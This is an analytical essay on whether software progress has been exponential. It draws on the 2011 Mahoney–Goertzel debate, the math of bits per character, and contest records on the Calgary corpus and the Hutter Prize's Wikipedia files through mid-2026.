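# Has software progress been exponential? The evidence from data compression and other benchmarks

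## The dispute of 2011 and the concepts it needs

Software progress is the improvement in what programs achieve on the same hardware. The computing power that a dollar buys has doubled every couple of years for decades, but there is no agreed growth rate for software. Programmers, economists and AI researchers have argued for more than twenty years over whether software improves at a comparable pace, and much of their disagreement comes from measuring different things. Some measure the size of a compressed file, and others measure running time, the computation that a better method saves, or how much a programmer can deliver in a year.

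People holding several of these positions debated them in June 2011 on a mailing list about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines with the full range of human mental abilities. Some argued that because software was not advancing exponentially, fast hardware would do little to bring about the Singularity, a hypothetical point at which machines overtake human intelligence and technology changes extremely fast. Matt Mahoney, a programmer known for his data compressors, pointed to "the roughly linear rate of progress in data compression" over the previous 14 years on the Calgary corpus, a set of 14 files that had been a standard test for compressors since 1987. On 15 June, Ben Goertzel (2011) quoted the remark and replied to it in a blog post, *Is Software Improving Exponentially?*

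Leonid Broukhis had run a contest since 1996 for the smallest archive that could reproduce the corpus. Mahoney's continuation of the record list goes from 759,881 bytes in September 1997 to 645,667 in January 2004, his own entry, and lower after that. Mahoney (1999) had also argued, in *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*, that compressing text as well as possible is harder than passing Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in written conversation. A program that could compute the true probability of everything people write could also compute the probability of every possible reply in a conversation, and choose its own replies accordingly. If that is right, compression records roughly measure progress towards AI, and a straight line in them is evidence against an explosion.

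Goertzel, an AI researcher who was building an AGI system called OpenCog, agreed with part of the criticism. He wrote that word processors and spreadsheets had not advanced exponentially, any more than forks and chairs had. But he thought that video games and scientific computing had, and his main evidence was the improvement in programming tools. In the 1980s he had written games for the Atari 400 and coded his own algorithms and data structures. By 2011 a novice could use existing libraries for all of this and build something far more complex with the same effort. He argued that people cite such progress less than hardware progress because it is harder to measure, and that this difficulty does not mean there has been none. He did not think that AGI depended much on text compression.

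The last point is a disagreement with Mahoney about what intelligence requires, and no growth curve can settle it. Goertzel's reply is weaker on the shape of the curve, because a list of things that have become much better is consistent with any rising line, straight or exponential. In some of his examples he also credits software with work that hardware did. He invited readers to compare what a laptop with an Nvidia graphics chip could do in 2011 with what the same money bought ten years earlier, and he described the gains as a coupled acceleration of hardware and software. That is probably a fair description, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from software. In the comments, a reader who had taken part in the mailing-list argument offered a cleaner comparison, between solvers for logical problems from the 1990s and then-current ones, with both run on the same machine. The improvement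 was large, but the reader conceded that two data points are little evidence of whether growth is exponential.

### Moore's law and the demand it put on software

In 1965 Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling about every year, and in 1975 he revised the doubling time to two years. People now use "Moore's law" loosely for exponential growth in computing power per dollar. In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, the economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2005), noted that doubling every two years gives a thousandfold increase in twenty years. Over the 14 years of Mahoney's comparison, it gives a factor of 128. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) tested six series covering storage, bandwidth, calculating speed and the cost of each, five of which reach back to the nineteenth century. They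 rejected a constant doubling time in all six because the doubling times had shrunk, which means that growth over these longer periods was faster than exponential.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil built the best-known forecast of the Singularity on trends like these. In *The Singularity*, a text on the website Edge, he expected a thousand dollars of hardware to match the brain's raw calculating power, which he put at 20 million billion calculations per second. But he granted that without the software "you just have an extremely fast calculator". A forecast of human-level machines based on transistor trends therefore needs a second trend, in software or in the knowledge people use to write it, that keeps up with the first. Kurzweil argued that knowledge of how the brain works is also growing exponentially.

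Critics attacked this link early. In *One Half a Manifesto*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier complained that software is brittle and that the problems processors have to solve grow along with the processors. A reader commenting on John Q's essay wrote, "There is no Moore's Law for software quality." A few months after the exchange between Mahoney and Goertzel, the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves took up the theme in *Technology Review*. According to AI Impacts' summary, *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, that one route to that software is a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, and that such an understanding is unlikely by 2045 unless science accelerates massively. Kurzweil (2011) replied in *Kurzweil Responds* that he had heard for a decade that hardware might be exponential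 while "software is stuck in the mud", and that he had written *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) to answer this objection, among others.

Goertzel's post referred readers to eight of Kurzweil's slides for evidence. Kurzweil had made an earlier version of the case in *One Half of an Argument* (2001), a reply to Lanier. He wrote there that the price-performance of software had improved dramatically in virtually every area, and gave speech recognition as his example. In 1985 a package cost $5,000, knew 1,000 words, could not follow continuous speech, needed three hours of training and made many mistakes; by 2001 the price was $50.

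A hundredfold fall in price over 16 years is a halving about every 2.4 years, which is close to the pace of Moore's law. But the fall also reflects changes in hardware and the market. The buyer in 2001 ran the program on a machine a few hundred times more powerful than one from 16 years earlier, and a publisher who sells to a mass market can charge less for the same work. The comparison might look quite different with hardware held fixed, and it again consists of two data points. In *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, AI Impacts makes a related complaint that the book describes software as developing "fast" without comparing its speed with that of hardware or stating it in years.

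Kurzweil also had a general theory behind the example. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* he contrasted an "intuitive linear" view of progress, which he thought most forecasters hold, with a "historical exponential" one. Lanier asked whether he was choosing the points that fitted his curves. Kurzweil replied that the exponential became clearer as he added more points. He also said that each technology follows its own S-curve, rising steeply and then levelling off, while the sequence of technologies keeps the overall trend going. But the devices he named in that reply were calculating machines, so it gives little support for exponential progress in software. The S-curves do give him an answer to Mahoney, since text compression could be one technology on the flat part of its curve. They also make the theory difficult to test, because a defender can say the same of any benchmark that shows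 slow progress.

The AI researcher François Chollet reached the opposite conclusion from his own experience in *The Singularity is not coming*. He saw roughly linear progress in every field he knew, though he also gave no unit for it. He thought that people usually defend exponential claims with bad metrics, such as the number of patents filed per year, which tracks how many people work in a field.

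### Linear, exponential and slowing progress

Suppose a program scores 100 on a test and its successor a year later scores 150. If the next two yearly scores are 200 and 250, progress is linear, because the score rises by 50 points every year. If they are 225 and 337.5, progress is exponential, because the score rises by 50 percent every year. If they are 175 and 187.5, progress is slowing, because the yearly gain shrinks both in points (50, 25, 12.5) and in percent (50, 17, 7). The percentage gain also shrinks in the linear case (50, 33, 25), so steady linear progress looks like a slowdown to someone who expects exponential growth. On a logarithmic chart, where each step up multiplies the value by the same factor, exponential growth is a straight line and linear growth is a curve that flattens.

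All three series agree for the first two years. Real data are noisy, so it can take a long record to tell them apart, and even then the answer may hold only for the years on record. Nagy and colleagues had this problem with hardware, where the rival curves they fitted were close together within the range of the data but diverged widely beyond it.

A more awkward problem is that the same history can fall into a different class when the unit changes. Data compression shows this better than most subjects because its usual unit is logarithmic.

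### Why better prediction makes a smaller file

Lossless compression means rewriting a file in fewer bytes so that the original can be restored exactly. A computer normally stores each character of plain English text in one byte, or eight bits, whether the letter is common or rare. A compressor saves space by giving short codes to the symbols it predicts are likely and longer codes to the rest.

The ideal code length for a symbol depends on the symbol's probability. If two symbols are equally likely, one yes-or-no answer identifies the right one, so a symbol with probability 1/2 takes one bit. If sixteen are equally likely, four answers narrow them down to eight, four, two and then one, so a symbol with probability 1/16 takes four bits. In general, a symbol that the compressor predicted with probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits. This length can be a fraction of a bit. After a "q" in English,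 a compressor that assigns "u" a probability of 0.98 needs about 0.03 bits for it. Practical coders can get close to these fractional lengths by encoding a whole run of symbols together as a single number.

The program that restores the file makes the same predictions from the text it has already recovered, so it can work out which symbol each code stands for without any other information. How well this kind of compressor works depends entirely on its predictions, so Mahoney's *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* treats compressing text and modelling language as the same task.

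Bits per character is the compressed size in bits divided by the number of characters. An ordinary text file uses 8 bits per character before compression, and a lower number means better compression. If a compressor predicts four characters with probabilities 1/2, 1/2, 1/16 and 1/2, they take 1 + 1 + 4 + 1 = 7 bits instead of 32, or 1.75 bits per character. The Calgary corpus holds 3,141,622 bytes, so Mahoney's record of January 2004 works out to about 1.64 bits per character (strictly per byte, since some of the files are not text).

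The costs add up while the probabilities multiply. The four probabilities above have a product of 1/128, and −log₂ of 1/128 is again 7. A program that shaves a fixed number of bits off a file has therefore multiplied the probability it gave to that file by a fixed factor. An invented series of yearly records shows what this does to a trend:

| Year | Bits per character | Original size ÷ compressed size | Typical probability given to the right character |
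| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4 | 2 | 1/16 |
| 1 | 3 | 2.67 | 1/8 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1 | 8 | 1/2 |

Progress is linear when measured in bits per character, which fall by one each year. It is exponential when measured by the probability given to the right character (a geometric mean over the file), which doubles every year. It is faster than exponential when measured by the compression ratio, which grows by 33, 50 and then 100 percent a year. All the columns describe the same programs. The series cannot continue, because removing one more bit per character would shrink the file to nothing, and real text reaches its compression limit well before that.

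"Roughly linear" is a weaker criticism of software than it sounds. Compressed size shrinks towards a limit, so it cannot grow the way transistor counts do. A straight-line decline is also better than a constant percentage saving, which would remove fewer bytes each year. This does not make Mahoney wrong, since someone who pays for storage pays by the byte and may not care how the probabilities have changed. But his argument depends a good deal on measuring progress in bytes.

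The choice of units matters outside compression too. John Q mentioned weather forecasting as a problem where linear improvements in performance take exponential growth in computation, and *Summary: Against the singularity hypothesis* cites work by Thompson and colleagues (2022) that found linear gains in performance from exponential gains in hardware. If, for example, each extra day of reliable forecast takes ten times the computation, and better programs add one day every decade on an unchanged machine, then software progress is linear when measured in days but exponential when measured by the hardware the old programs would need to match the new forecasts, which grows tenfold every decade.

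### Four things that software progress can mean

Mahoney meant getting a better result from the same machine. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines algorithmic progress the same way, as better performance per fixed amount of hardware. Performance is measured in whatever unit the test uses, such as bytes or a chess rating, so the shape of the growth curve depends partly on the unit. Faster computers can also contribute to a file-size record unless the rules limit running time, because a compressor that blends the predictions of more models usually produces a smaller file but takes longer.

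Progress can also mean getting the same result in less time, which leaves far more room for large improvements. Cutting a calculation from an hour to a second makes it 3,600 times faster. But a text compressor that has reached two bits per character could at best halve the file again, if Claude Shannon's 1950 estimate of about one bit per character for English, which Mahoney cites, is roughly correct.

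Reducing computation is different from reducing time, because a program that spreads its work over ten processors finishes sooner without doing any less. Epoch AI, in *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress*, defines software progress in AI as a reduction, through better algorithms or data, in the training compute (the arithmetic that goes into building a model) needed to reach a given level of capability. The factor by which the compute falls is the compute-equivalent gain. It is a natural unit for comparison with Moore's law, and people still dispute its growth. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* rejects claims of exponential gains in training efficiency for language models. It argues in part that optimisations for a particular hardware set-up always hit a ceiling, and that some important changes, such as training on human feedback, cannot properly be expressed as efficiency.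 Goertzel had said something similar about programming tools.

His own case rested on more software per programmer. This is the hardest of the four to count, because a game from 2011 and a game from 1983 are hardly the same product, and gains in it can come at the expense of the others. One commenter under John Q's essay described programming since the 1960s as a series of trades, from hand-tuned machine instructions to high-level languages and then to portable, object-oriented code, each of which gave up some efficiency to make the programmer's work simpler. On the same machine, the later program may well run slower than the one it replaced, even though it took a fraction of the time to write.

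## Contest records on the Calgary corpus, 1997 to 2010

Mahoney's remark about linear progress is based on twelve records in one small contest. The contest used the Calgary corpus, a set of 14 files from Ian Witten, Tim Bell and John Cleary at the University of Calgary. The largest file is Thomas Hardy's novel *Far from the Madding Crowd*, which makes up about a quarter of the corpus. Nine others are also text, including a textbook on computer speech, Usenet postings, a bibliography and source code in three programming languages. The remaining four are two compiled programs, a file of seismic readings and a fax scan of a page from a French textbook.

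Leonid Broukhis ran the contest from May 1996 to May 2016. Each entrant submitted an archive that could restore all 14 files, and the score was the combined size of the archive and the decompression program. Without this rule, anyone could win with a "decompressor" that already contained the files. The score also included the length of file names, because names can hold data too. A program called barf deletes the first byte of a file and records it in the file's extension each time it runs. Mahoney (2010) notes in *Data Compression Explained* that, without such precautions, a program like this could appear to compress files to zero bytes. In the winning entry of 2010, the compressed data took 572,465 bytes and the decompressor 7,700.

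The prize was small and its terms varied. At one stage Broukhis paid a dollar for every 111 bytes saved, and at that rate the whole improvement from 1997 to 2010 would have earned about $1,600. He also relaxed the limits on the computer. In 2001 a program had 24 hours on a Windows PC with 64 MB of memory, and later entries could use up to 800 MB. Mahoney, who took over the contest in 2016 without prize money, allows six hours and 4 GB on a newer processor, and requires each record to beat the last by at least 1,000 bytes. His page gives these records (the bits per character follow from the size of the corpus):

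| Date | Author | Size in bytes | Bits per character |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sep 1997 | Malcolm Taylor | 759,881 | 1.94 |
| Aug 2001 | Maxim Smirnov | 692,154 | 1.76 |
| Sep 2001 | Maxim Smirnov | 680,558 | 1.73 |
| Nov 2002 | Serge Voskoboynikov | 653,720 | 1.66 |
| Jan 2004 | Matt Mahoney | 645,667 | 1.64 |
| Apr 2004 | Alexander Rhatushnyak | 637,116 | 1.62 |
| Dec 2004 | Alexander Rhatushnyak | 608,980 | 1.55 |
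| Apr 2005 | Przemysław Skibiński | 603,416 | 1.54 |
| Oct 2005 | Alexander Rhatushnyak | 596,314 | 1.52 |
| Dec 2005 | Alexander Rhatushnyak | 593,620 | 1.51 |
| May 2006 | Alexander Rhatushnyak | 589,863 | 1.50 |
| Jul 2010 | Alexander Rhatushnyak | 580,170 | 1.48 |

The page lists no record after July 2010.

### The shape of the record

The record fell by 179,711 bytes, or 24 percent, in 12.8 years. That is equivalent to a constant decline of either about 14,000 bytes a year or 2.1 percent a year.

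The first and last records cannot show whether a straight line or a constant-percentage curve describes the improvement better. Halfway between them, in early 2004, the line stands at 670,026 bytes and the curve at 663,973, a difference of less than 1 percent. People who knew the contest well described it both ways. Jim Bowery's *Introducing the Hutter Prize for Lossless Compression of Human Knowledge* (August 2006) put its history of improvement at "about 3% per year", which was accurate at the time. Five years later, Mahoney called it roughly linear.

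The actual record in early 2004 was 645,667 bytes, well below both the line and the curve, so more than half of the gain came in the first half of the period. Progress then slowed in both bytes and percentage terms. The record fell by about 20,000 bytes a year, or 3.0 percent, up to December 2005, and by about 2,900 bytes a year, or 0.5 percent, from then until July 2010.

Progress sped up before it slowed. The record fell by about 17,000 bytes a year from 1997 to August 2001, 19,000 from then to January 2004, and 27,000 from then to December 2005. The year 2004 alone accounts for a quarter of the whole fall. At the end of 2005, there was good reason to expect the fall to continue. At the average pace up to that point, a straight line would have reached about 501,000 bytes by July 2010, and a constant percentage about 517,000. The actual record was 580,170. Both forecasts missed by far more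 than they differed from each other, which is a good reason not to put much weight on the choice between them.

A linear decline also can't continue forever. At 14,000 bytes a year, the record would reach zero in 2051, about 41 years after the last one was set. A decline by a constant percentage would never reach zero, but it too would eventually pass below the entropy floor, the number of bits per character that no predictor can beat. "Roughly linear" is a fair description of the years to 2005, but it overstates the progress after that, since by 2011 the record had dropped by only 2.3 percent in more than five years. This slowdown would have supported Mahoney's argument even better than a linear decline.

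Changing the unit doesn't much strengthen the case for exponential progress here. The typical probability that the winning programs gave to the correct byte rose from about 26 percent in 1997 to 36 percent in 2010. At that average rate it doubles every 28 years, compared with every two years for the number of transistors on a chip under Moore's law.

### How the winning programs worked

Up to 2003 every winner used a version of prediction by partial matching (PPM), which Cleary and Witten had published in 1984. A PPM compressor looks for earlier occurrences of the last few characters in the file and predicts that whatever followed them before will follow them again. Knoll and de Freitas (2011), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Predictive Coding with PAQ*, work through the string "abracadabra". Suppose the program looks back at most two characters. The string ends in "ra", which has occurred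 once before, followed by "c". Because "ra" has occurred only once before, the program gives "c" a probability of just 1/2 and keeps the other half for an "escape", meaning that something else comes next. After an escape it uses the shorter context "a", which has been followed by "b" twice, "c" once and "d" once, and there it gives "b" a probability of 2/7.

If the next letter is "c", coding it takes one bit. If it is "b", the program has to code the escape and then the letter, with a combined probability of 1/2 × 2/7 = 1/7, which takes 2.8 bits. Long contexts give better predictions than short ones but turn up less often. PPM programs differ partly in how they divide the probability between long and short contexts. The early contest winners were custom versions of their authors' PPM compressors.

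Mahoney took a different approach in January 2002 with a program called PAQ1. It uses context mixing, which blends many models' predictions of the next bit. Each model supplies two counts, for how often a 0 and how often a 1 came next in similar situations (Mahoney 2002, *The PAQ1 Data Compression Program*). The program adds up the counts, giving longer contexts more weight. If two models have equal weight, for example, and one contributes nine 1s and no 0s while the other contributes one 1 and two 0s, the blend is ten 1s out of twelve, or 83 percent. A model with plenty of consistent evidence therefore outweighs one with little, and an uninformative model does little harm. PAQ1 also gives older evidence less weight, because words and patterns tend to cluster in one part of a file.

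The main attraction was that a programmer could add a model for a particular kind of data without redesigning the rest. PAQ1 already had one for English words and one for tables with fixed-length rows. Later versions added more models, adjusted the weight of each based on past prediction errors, and eventually combined the predictions with a small neural network.

PAQ1 compressed the corpus to 716,704 bytes, which did not beat Smirnov's record of 680,558. But its successor PAQ6 reached about 647,000 bytes by the end of 2003. Mahoney set his record in January 2004 with a tailored version of PAQ6, and every record since has come from the same family. This fits Kurzweil's succession of S-curves fairly well, since the steepest gains in the series came just after context mixing replaced PPM. On Kurzweil's theory, though, another method should have followed, and none has yet produced a record on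 this corpus.

The gains also came disproportionately from files that are not text. Knoll and de Freitas give figures for each file under one of the best PPM programs and under PAQ8L, a PAQ version from 2007. PAQ8L's output was 6 percent smaller for the Hardy novel (2.01 bits per character, down from 2.14), 31 percent smaller for the compiled Macintosh program and half the size for the fax scan. If we convert all 14 results into bytes, the four files that are not text account for just over half of the saving, although they make up only 28 percent of the corpus. Mahoney's case for compression as a test of AI was about predicting what people write, which has little to do with modeling fax scans. The novel is the closest file in the corpus to his test, and the saving there was rather small.

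### Six people and a small prize

Only six people hold records in the contest, and one of them, Alexander Rhatushnyak, holds half. He has developed compression algorithms since the 1990s (Global Data Compression Competition, 2020). He made six of the seven improvements after January 2004, which removed about 60,000 of the 65,000 bytes saved in that time. The list understates how quickly he worked because it leaves out intermediate entries. Between April and July 2004, he went from 637,116 bytes to 609,650 in four steps. The shape of a curve like this therefore depends partly on when one skilled person had time to work on the problem.

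The slowdown is hard to interpret because PAQ's developers also turned to other work. In August 2006, a few months after the record of 589,863 bytes, the Hutter Prize opened with a fund of 50,000 euros for compressing a sample of Wikipedia. Rhatushnyak won it with PAQ versions he had tuned for English text. From 2007 to 2009, according to Mahoney's version history, the other PAQ developers worked largely on better models for photographs, bitmaps and sound recordings, but the Calgary corpus contains no photographs or sound. The record may have stalled because the remaining savings were hard to find, or because the people who could find them had moved to a contest that paid better. Both are probably true to some extent, and we can't separate their effects using the Calgary record alone.

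### Whether faster computers did the work

Hardware seems to have contributed less to the gains than the relaxed limits might suggest, at least directly. Smirnov's winning program of 2001 needed 27 seconds to decompress the corpus on a 750 MHz PC, under a limit of 24 hours. The later winning programs were much slower. On one laptop, Mahoney timed Voskoboynikov's PPM compressor at 23 seconds and PAQ8L, which produced a file 12 percent smaller, at 411 seconds, still under seven minutes. The early winners could have used far more time than they did, but they lacked a way of turning it into smaller files.

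Memory mattered a little more. PAQ6 compressed the corpus to 655,694 bytes with 64 MB and to 647,646 with 808 MB, a difference of 1.2 percent. If Broukhis had kept his old limit, the record of January 2004 would probably have been about 8,000 bytes larger, a small part of the 114,000 bytes cut since 1997. In 2002 Mahoney had expected future advances in compression to come from more memory and a better understanding of particular kinds of data. On a corpus of three megabytes, most of the gain came from better understanding of the data.

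Faster machines also helped by letting developers try more ideas in the same time, which these figures don't measure. To find out whether a new model is worth keeping, a developer has to run the whole program again, and one run of Rhatushnyak's 2004 compressor took over 20 minutes on the 750 MHz PC.

### Tuning to the files

Everyone who entered the contest had the 14 files and could study them for as long as they liked. The worry that this would distort results is about as old as the record list. In 1997 Ross Arnold and Tim Bell observed in *A corpus for the evaluation of lossless compression algorithms* that recent gains on the Calgary corpus had been small, and warned that programmers might be fine-tuning their methods to it, so that the gains would not carry over to other files. Bell had helped to assemble the Calgary corpus, and he and Arnold now assembled a replacement, the Canterbury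 corpus, by a more careful procedure. They gathered about 800 files, sorted them by type, and compressed each one with several methods. From each group they picked the file whose compressed size was closest to the trend for its type.

Arnold and Bell compared six well-known methods on both corpora and got the same ranking, so the Calgary corpus was still a good guide to which general method was better. They also concluded that a difference of as little as 0.1 bits per character between high-performance methods was significant. The contest record fell by 0.46 bits per character in all, well over that amount. The fall after December 2005 was 0.03 bits, and an improvement that small might not show up on other files.

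However, none of the six methods was a contest entry, and contestants had much stronger reasons to exploit the particular files. As a safeguard, Broukhis required entrants in 2001 to show that their method could compress an unfamiliar file to within 10 percent of the size achieved by gzip, a common and fairly weak compressor. But the best programs of the time beat gzip by 30 to 40 percent, so an entry could lose its whole advantage over gzip on new data and still pass.

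Mahoney looked for tuning in 2002 by altering the files in ways that should not affect a general method. In one test he cut a strip eight pixels wide from the edge of the fax scan, which removed one blank byte from every row. Most programs compressed the result to about 45,000 bytes, as before. RK, a compressor by the contest's first winner, Malcolm Taylor, had compressed the original to 30,684 bytes but compressed the shorter file to 48,252. Taylor later confirmed that RK swapped the rows and columns of the image, and Mahoney concluded that it had a model specific to this one file. In another test he applied a simple cipher to the Hardy novel, replacing each byte value with another. All the programs did 1 to 8 percent worse because they had built-in assumptions about how computers encode English text.

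The two results should be treated differently, because knowing something about English helps with any English text, while knowing the width of one fax scan helps with very little else. Such file-specific knowledge still helped a lot in the contest. Smirnov's 2001 entry beat PPMONSTR, a leading general-purpose compressor, by about 42,000 bytes when both handled the files separately, and half of that lead came from the fax scan. Mahoney thought adding more such models to PAQ1 would further improve its benchmark scores, but saw "little point in doing so".

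Small leads on the corpus didn't always hold up on other data. PAQ1 beat the PPM program PPMD by 4 percent on the Calgary files but lost to it by 6 percent on 28 megabytes of Reuters news articles. The larger gain from PPM to context mixing held up better. By the end of 2009, a descendant of PAQ ranked first by compressed size on several other benchmarks, including one whose test files are not public. Tuning therefore explains part of the record, and probably a good part of its smaller steps, but the move to context mixing was a real advance.

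### The same corpus measured in seconds

The contest rewarded small files but not speed, so its records don't show when a program matched an old size in less time. Mahoney's laptop timings partly fill this gap, because he ran programs from different years on the same machine. PAQ6, from 2003, took 140 seconds to compress the corpus to 647,110 bytes. Six years later, Sami Runsas's nanozip compressed it to 647,440 bytes in 7.6 seconds. That is 18 times faster for nearly the same size, or a halving of the time about every 17 months. Over roughly the same years, improvement in the contest's size record slowed almost to a stop.

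That rate can't be taken as typical, because Mahoney had written PAQ6 for size at the expense of speed, which left a lot of room for a faster program. An older pair of programs shows slower improvement. Boa, a PPM compressor from 1998, compressed the corpus to 776,273 bytes in 9.6 seconds. A program called bsc from 2010 produced a slightly smaller archive in 1.1 seconds, so the time halved about every four years. Two pairs from a table of more than a hundred programs can't establish an exponential trend, but even in this second pair, speed increased by a factor of nearly nine in twelve years, while the winning archive shrank by a quarter.

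## Contest records on Wikipedia text and later contests, 2006 to 2026

The Calgary corpus is only three megabytes long, so a compressor has little text to learn from. The Hutter Prize offered a larger file and more money, which makes it a fair test of whether the slow trend was peculiar to the Calgary corpus. Contestants first compressed enwik8, the first 100 million bytes of a 2006 copy of English Wikipedia. In February 2020 the contest moved to enwik9, the first billion bytes. *Hutter Prize Goes Big* (Bowery, 2020) compared this to the amount a person can read in a lifetime.

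Marcus Hutter, an AI professor, funds the Hutter Prize, hoping to encourage progress towards AGI. Mahoney, who helps run the contest, links compression to prediction. The prize's FAQ page, *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, starts from the same link and adds that acting well depends on predicting well.

### What the rules hold fixed

The score is the size of the compression program plus the size of an archive that unpacks itself into the original file. An entry must beat the record by at least 1 percent. The prize is the percentage improvement multiplied by a nominal fund of 500,000 euros (50,000 before 2020), so a 1 percent gain on enwik9 earns 5,000 euros.

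The Hutter Prize rules allow 10 GB of memory and 100 GB of disk, and ban graphics processors (GPUs). The time limit is 70,000 hours divided by the machine's score on Geekbench 5, a standard speed test. A laptop scoring 1,427 gets 49 hours, and a machine twice as fast gets half as long. Entrants therefore can't gain computation by buying a newer processor, so this contest isolates software progress much better than the Calgary contest, whose organiser relaxed the limits over the years.

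The 1 percent minimum affects the shape of the record, because smaller improvements stay invisible until someone has collected enough of them. These are the prize's baselines and winning entries:

| File | Date | Author | Program | Size in bytes | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| enwik8 | Mar 2006 | Matt Mahoney | paq8f | 18,324,887 | baseline |
| enwik8 | Sep 2006 | Alexander Rhatushnyak | paq8hp5 | 17,073,018 | 6.8% |
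| enwik8 | May 2007 | Alexander Rhatushnyak | paq8hp12 | 16,481,655 | 3.5% |
| enwik8 | May 2009 | Alexander Rhatushnyak | decomp8 | 15,949,688 | 3.2% |
| enwik8 | Nov 2017 | Alexander Rhatushnyak | phda9 | 15,284,944 | 4.2% |
| enwik9 | Jul 2019 | Alexander Rhatushnyak | phda9v1.8 | 116,673,681 | baseline |
| enwik9 | May 2021 | Artemiy Margaritov | starlit | 115,352,938 | 1.1% |
| enwik9 | Jul 2023 | Saurabh Kumar | fast cmix | 114,156,155 | 1.0% |
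| enwik9 | Feb 2024 | Kaido Orav | fx-cmix | 112,578,322 | 1.4% |
| enwik9 | Sep 2024 | Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll | fx2-cmix | 110,793,128 | 1.6% |
| enwik9 | Jun 2026 | Ibrahim Marcouch and Kaido Orav | cmix-lex | 109,671,639 | 1.0% |
| enwik9 | Jul 2026 | David Freelan | cmix-obias | 108,521,870 | 1.0% |
| enwik9 | Jul 2026 | Vladimir Ivanov | fx2-cmix-T | 100,424,672 | 7.5% |

Up to June 2026, every saving on enwik9 was between 1.0 and 1.6 percent. People tended to submit soon after crossing the threshold, so the pace of progress shows mainly in the time between submissions.

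Enwik8 and enwik9 need separate trends, because a longer file gives a program more to learn from. Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* lists sizes for NNCP, a compressor by Fabrice Bellard, that work out to 1.19 bits per character for enwik8 and 0.85 for enwik9. Joining the two series would make it look like there was a sudden improvement in compression in 2019.

### The same slowdown on enwik8

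The enwik8 record fell by 17 percent in 11.6 years, or about 1.6 percent a year. It fell by 4.3 percent a year until May 2009, but by only 0.5 percent a year from then until November 2017.

Much of the early gain came within weeks. The Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* lists six entries by Rhatushnyak between 20 August and 25 September 2006, which cut the compressed size from 17.84 million bytes to 17.07 million. He was tuning an existing PAQ program to English text that no contest had used before, so easy savings were still available.

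The later rate of 0.5 percent a year is the same as on the Calgary corpus after 2005. The Calgary record might have stalled because contestants left for the Hutter Prize, but the Hutter Prize record then stalled too, despite more prize money and a much larger file. This makes it more likely that further savings had become hard to find. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Rhatushnyak won all four enwik8 awards and the record again depended on when he worked on it. He also didn't publish the source code of his winning entries, so other people couldn't build on them. The organisers have required winners to publish their source code since 2017.

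Faster hardware may also have slightly improved the later enwik8 figure. The 2009 winner ran for about nine hours on a Pentium 4, while the 2017 winner ran for about five hours on a much newer chip and so probably used more computation.

### Using up the time limit on enwik9

After the contest moved to enwik9, progress stalled again, and nobody beat the baseline for nearly a year. From January 2021, Hutter eased the target by 5,000 bytes a day, or about 1.5 percent a year, so that someone would eventually win. Margaritov then beat the original baseline by more than 1 percent, so he did not need the easier target.

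From July 2019 to September 2024 the record fell by 1.0 percent a year. Margaritov's improvement on Rhatushnyak's baseline came partly from more computation, since his program took about 50 hours and the baseline took about 23. Later winning programs all ran for between 43 and 50 hours on the prize's scale. They had little room to run longer, so their gains had to come from better programs. Between May 2021 and September 2024 the record fell by 1.2 percent a year.

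Unlike the early Calgary winners, people working on enwik9 already use all the time allowed and know many ways to use more, so a contestant who wants to add a model has to make another part of the program faster. Kumar won his 2023 award largely for making earlier programs faster, and some people objected that this was "mere" optimisation. In *Saurabh Kumar's fast-cmix wins €5187 Hutter Prize Award!*, Bowery (2023) defended it as a real contribution to research, arguing that AI researchers tend to favour ideas that suit their existing hardware and may dismiss good ones that don't.

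The program that set the September 2024 record is based on cmix, a context-mixing compressor in the PAQ family, and blends the predictions of 461 models. In *fx2-cmix*, Orav and Knoll (2024) describe removing 13 weaker predictors to make room for more elaborate ones. To save time, the program stops adjusting its blending weights wherever its error is already small. It also reduces words to their stems and keeps several running lists of recent words. Some of these lists leave out articles and conjunctions, so that the program can predict from the last few words that carry meaning.

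Orav and Knoll also changed the order in which the program reads Wikipedia. They used a neural network to turn each article into 1,024 numbers describing its content, reduced these to a single number, and sorted the articles by that number. This puts related articles close together, so what the program learns from one helps it predict the next. The entry includes the resulting order but not the neural network, and the rules don't limit the computation used to find an order.

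Some of this progress is specific to Wikipedia. The program treats the text inside templates, links and tags differently from ordinary sentences, and the rules allow compressors that work only on enwik9. Fraser (2026), in *The Hutter Prize*, doubts that anyone knows whether the winning programs are learning syntax, meaning or just formatting, and suspects that recent entries fit the file too closely. The organisers reply that such tuning helps only slightly, and that the big gains will come from programs that learn the rules of language from the data. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* objects that the size and hardware limits exclude the large models behind most recent progress in AI, and finds that the contest has had almost no influence on mainstream research. On this view, the record measures progress in a small and rather unusual branch of software.

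### Three awards in the summer of 2026

The record set in September 2024 stood for almost 22 months, until three winning entries arrived within four weeks. Marcouch and Orav's cmix-lex and Freelan's cmix-obias each narrowly cleared the 1 percent threshold. Five days after Freelan's entry, Ivanov's fx2-cmix-T cut the record by another 7.5 percent, leaving it 9.4 percent below the 2024 record. Ivanov received 37,300 euros for the 7.5 percent cut, in line with the prize's formula.

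Freelan made an existing program faster and used the time saved to compress the text further. He started from the published code of cmix-lex, and according to his page for *cmix-obias*, fifteen optimisations made the program 76 percent faster without skipping any of its learning steps. If that applied to the whole run, 50 hours of work would take about 28. He used the extra time to run a larger LSTM (long short-term memory), a type of neural network that reads a text in order and carries forward a running summary of it. He also added a small network that he had trained in advance, whose 23,002 bytes of weights count towards the score. The result was 1.15 million bytes, or 1.05 percent, smaller than that of cmix-lex. This is one of the smallest steps in the contest's table, although the speedup behind it was large.

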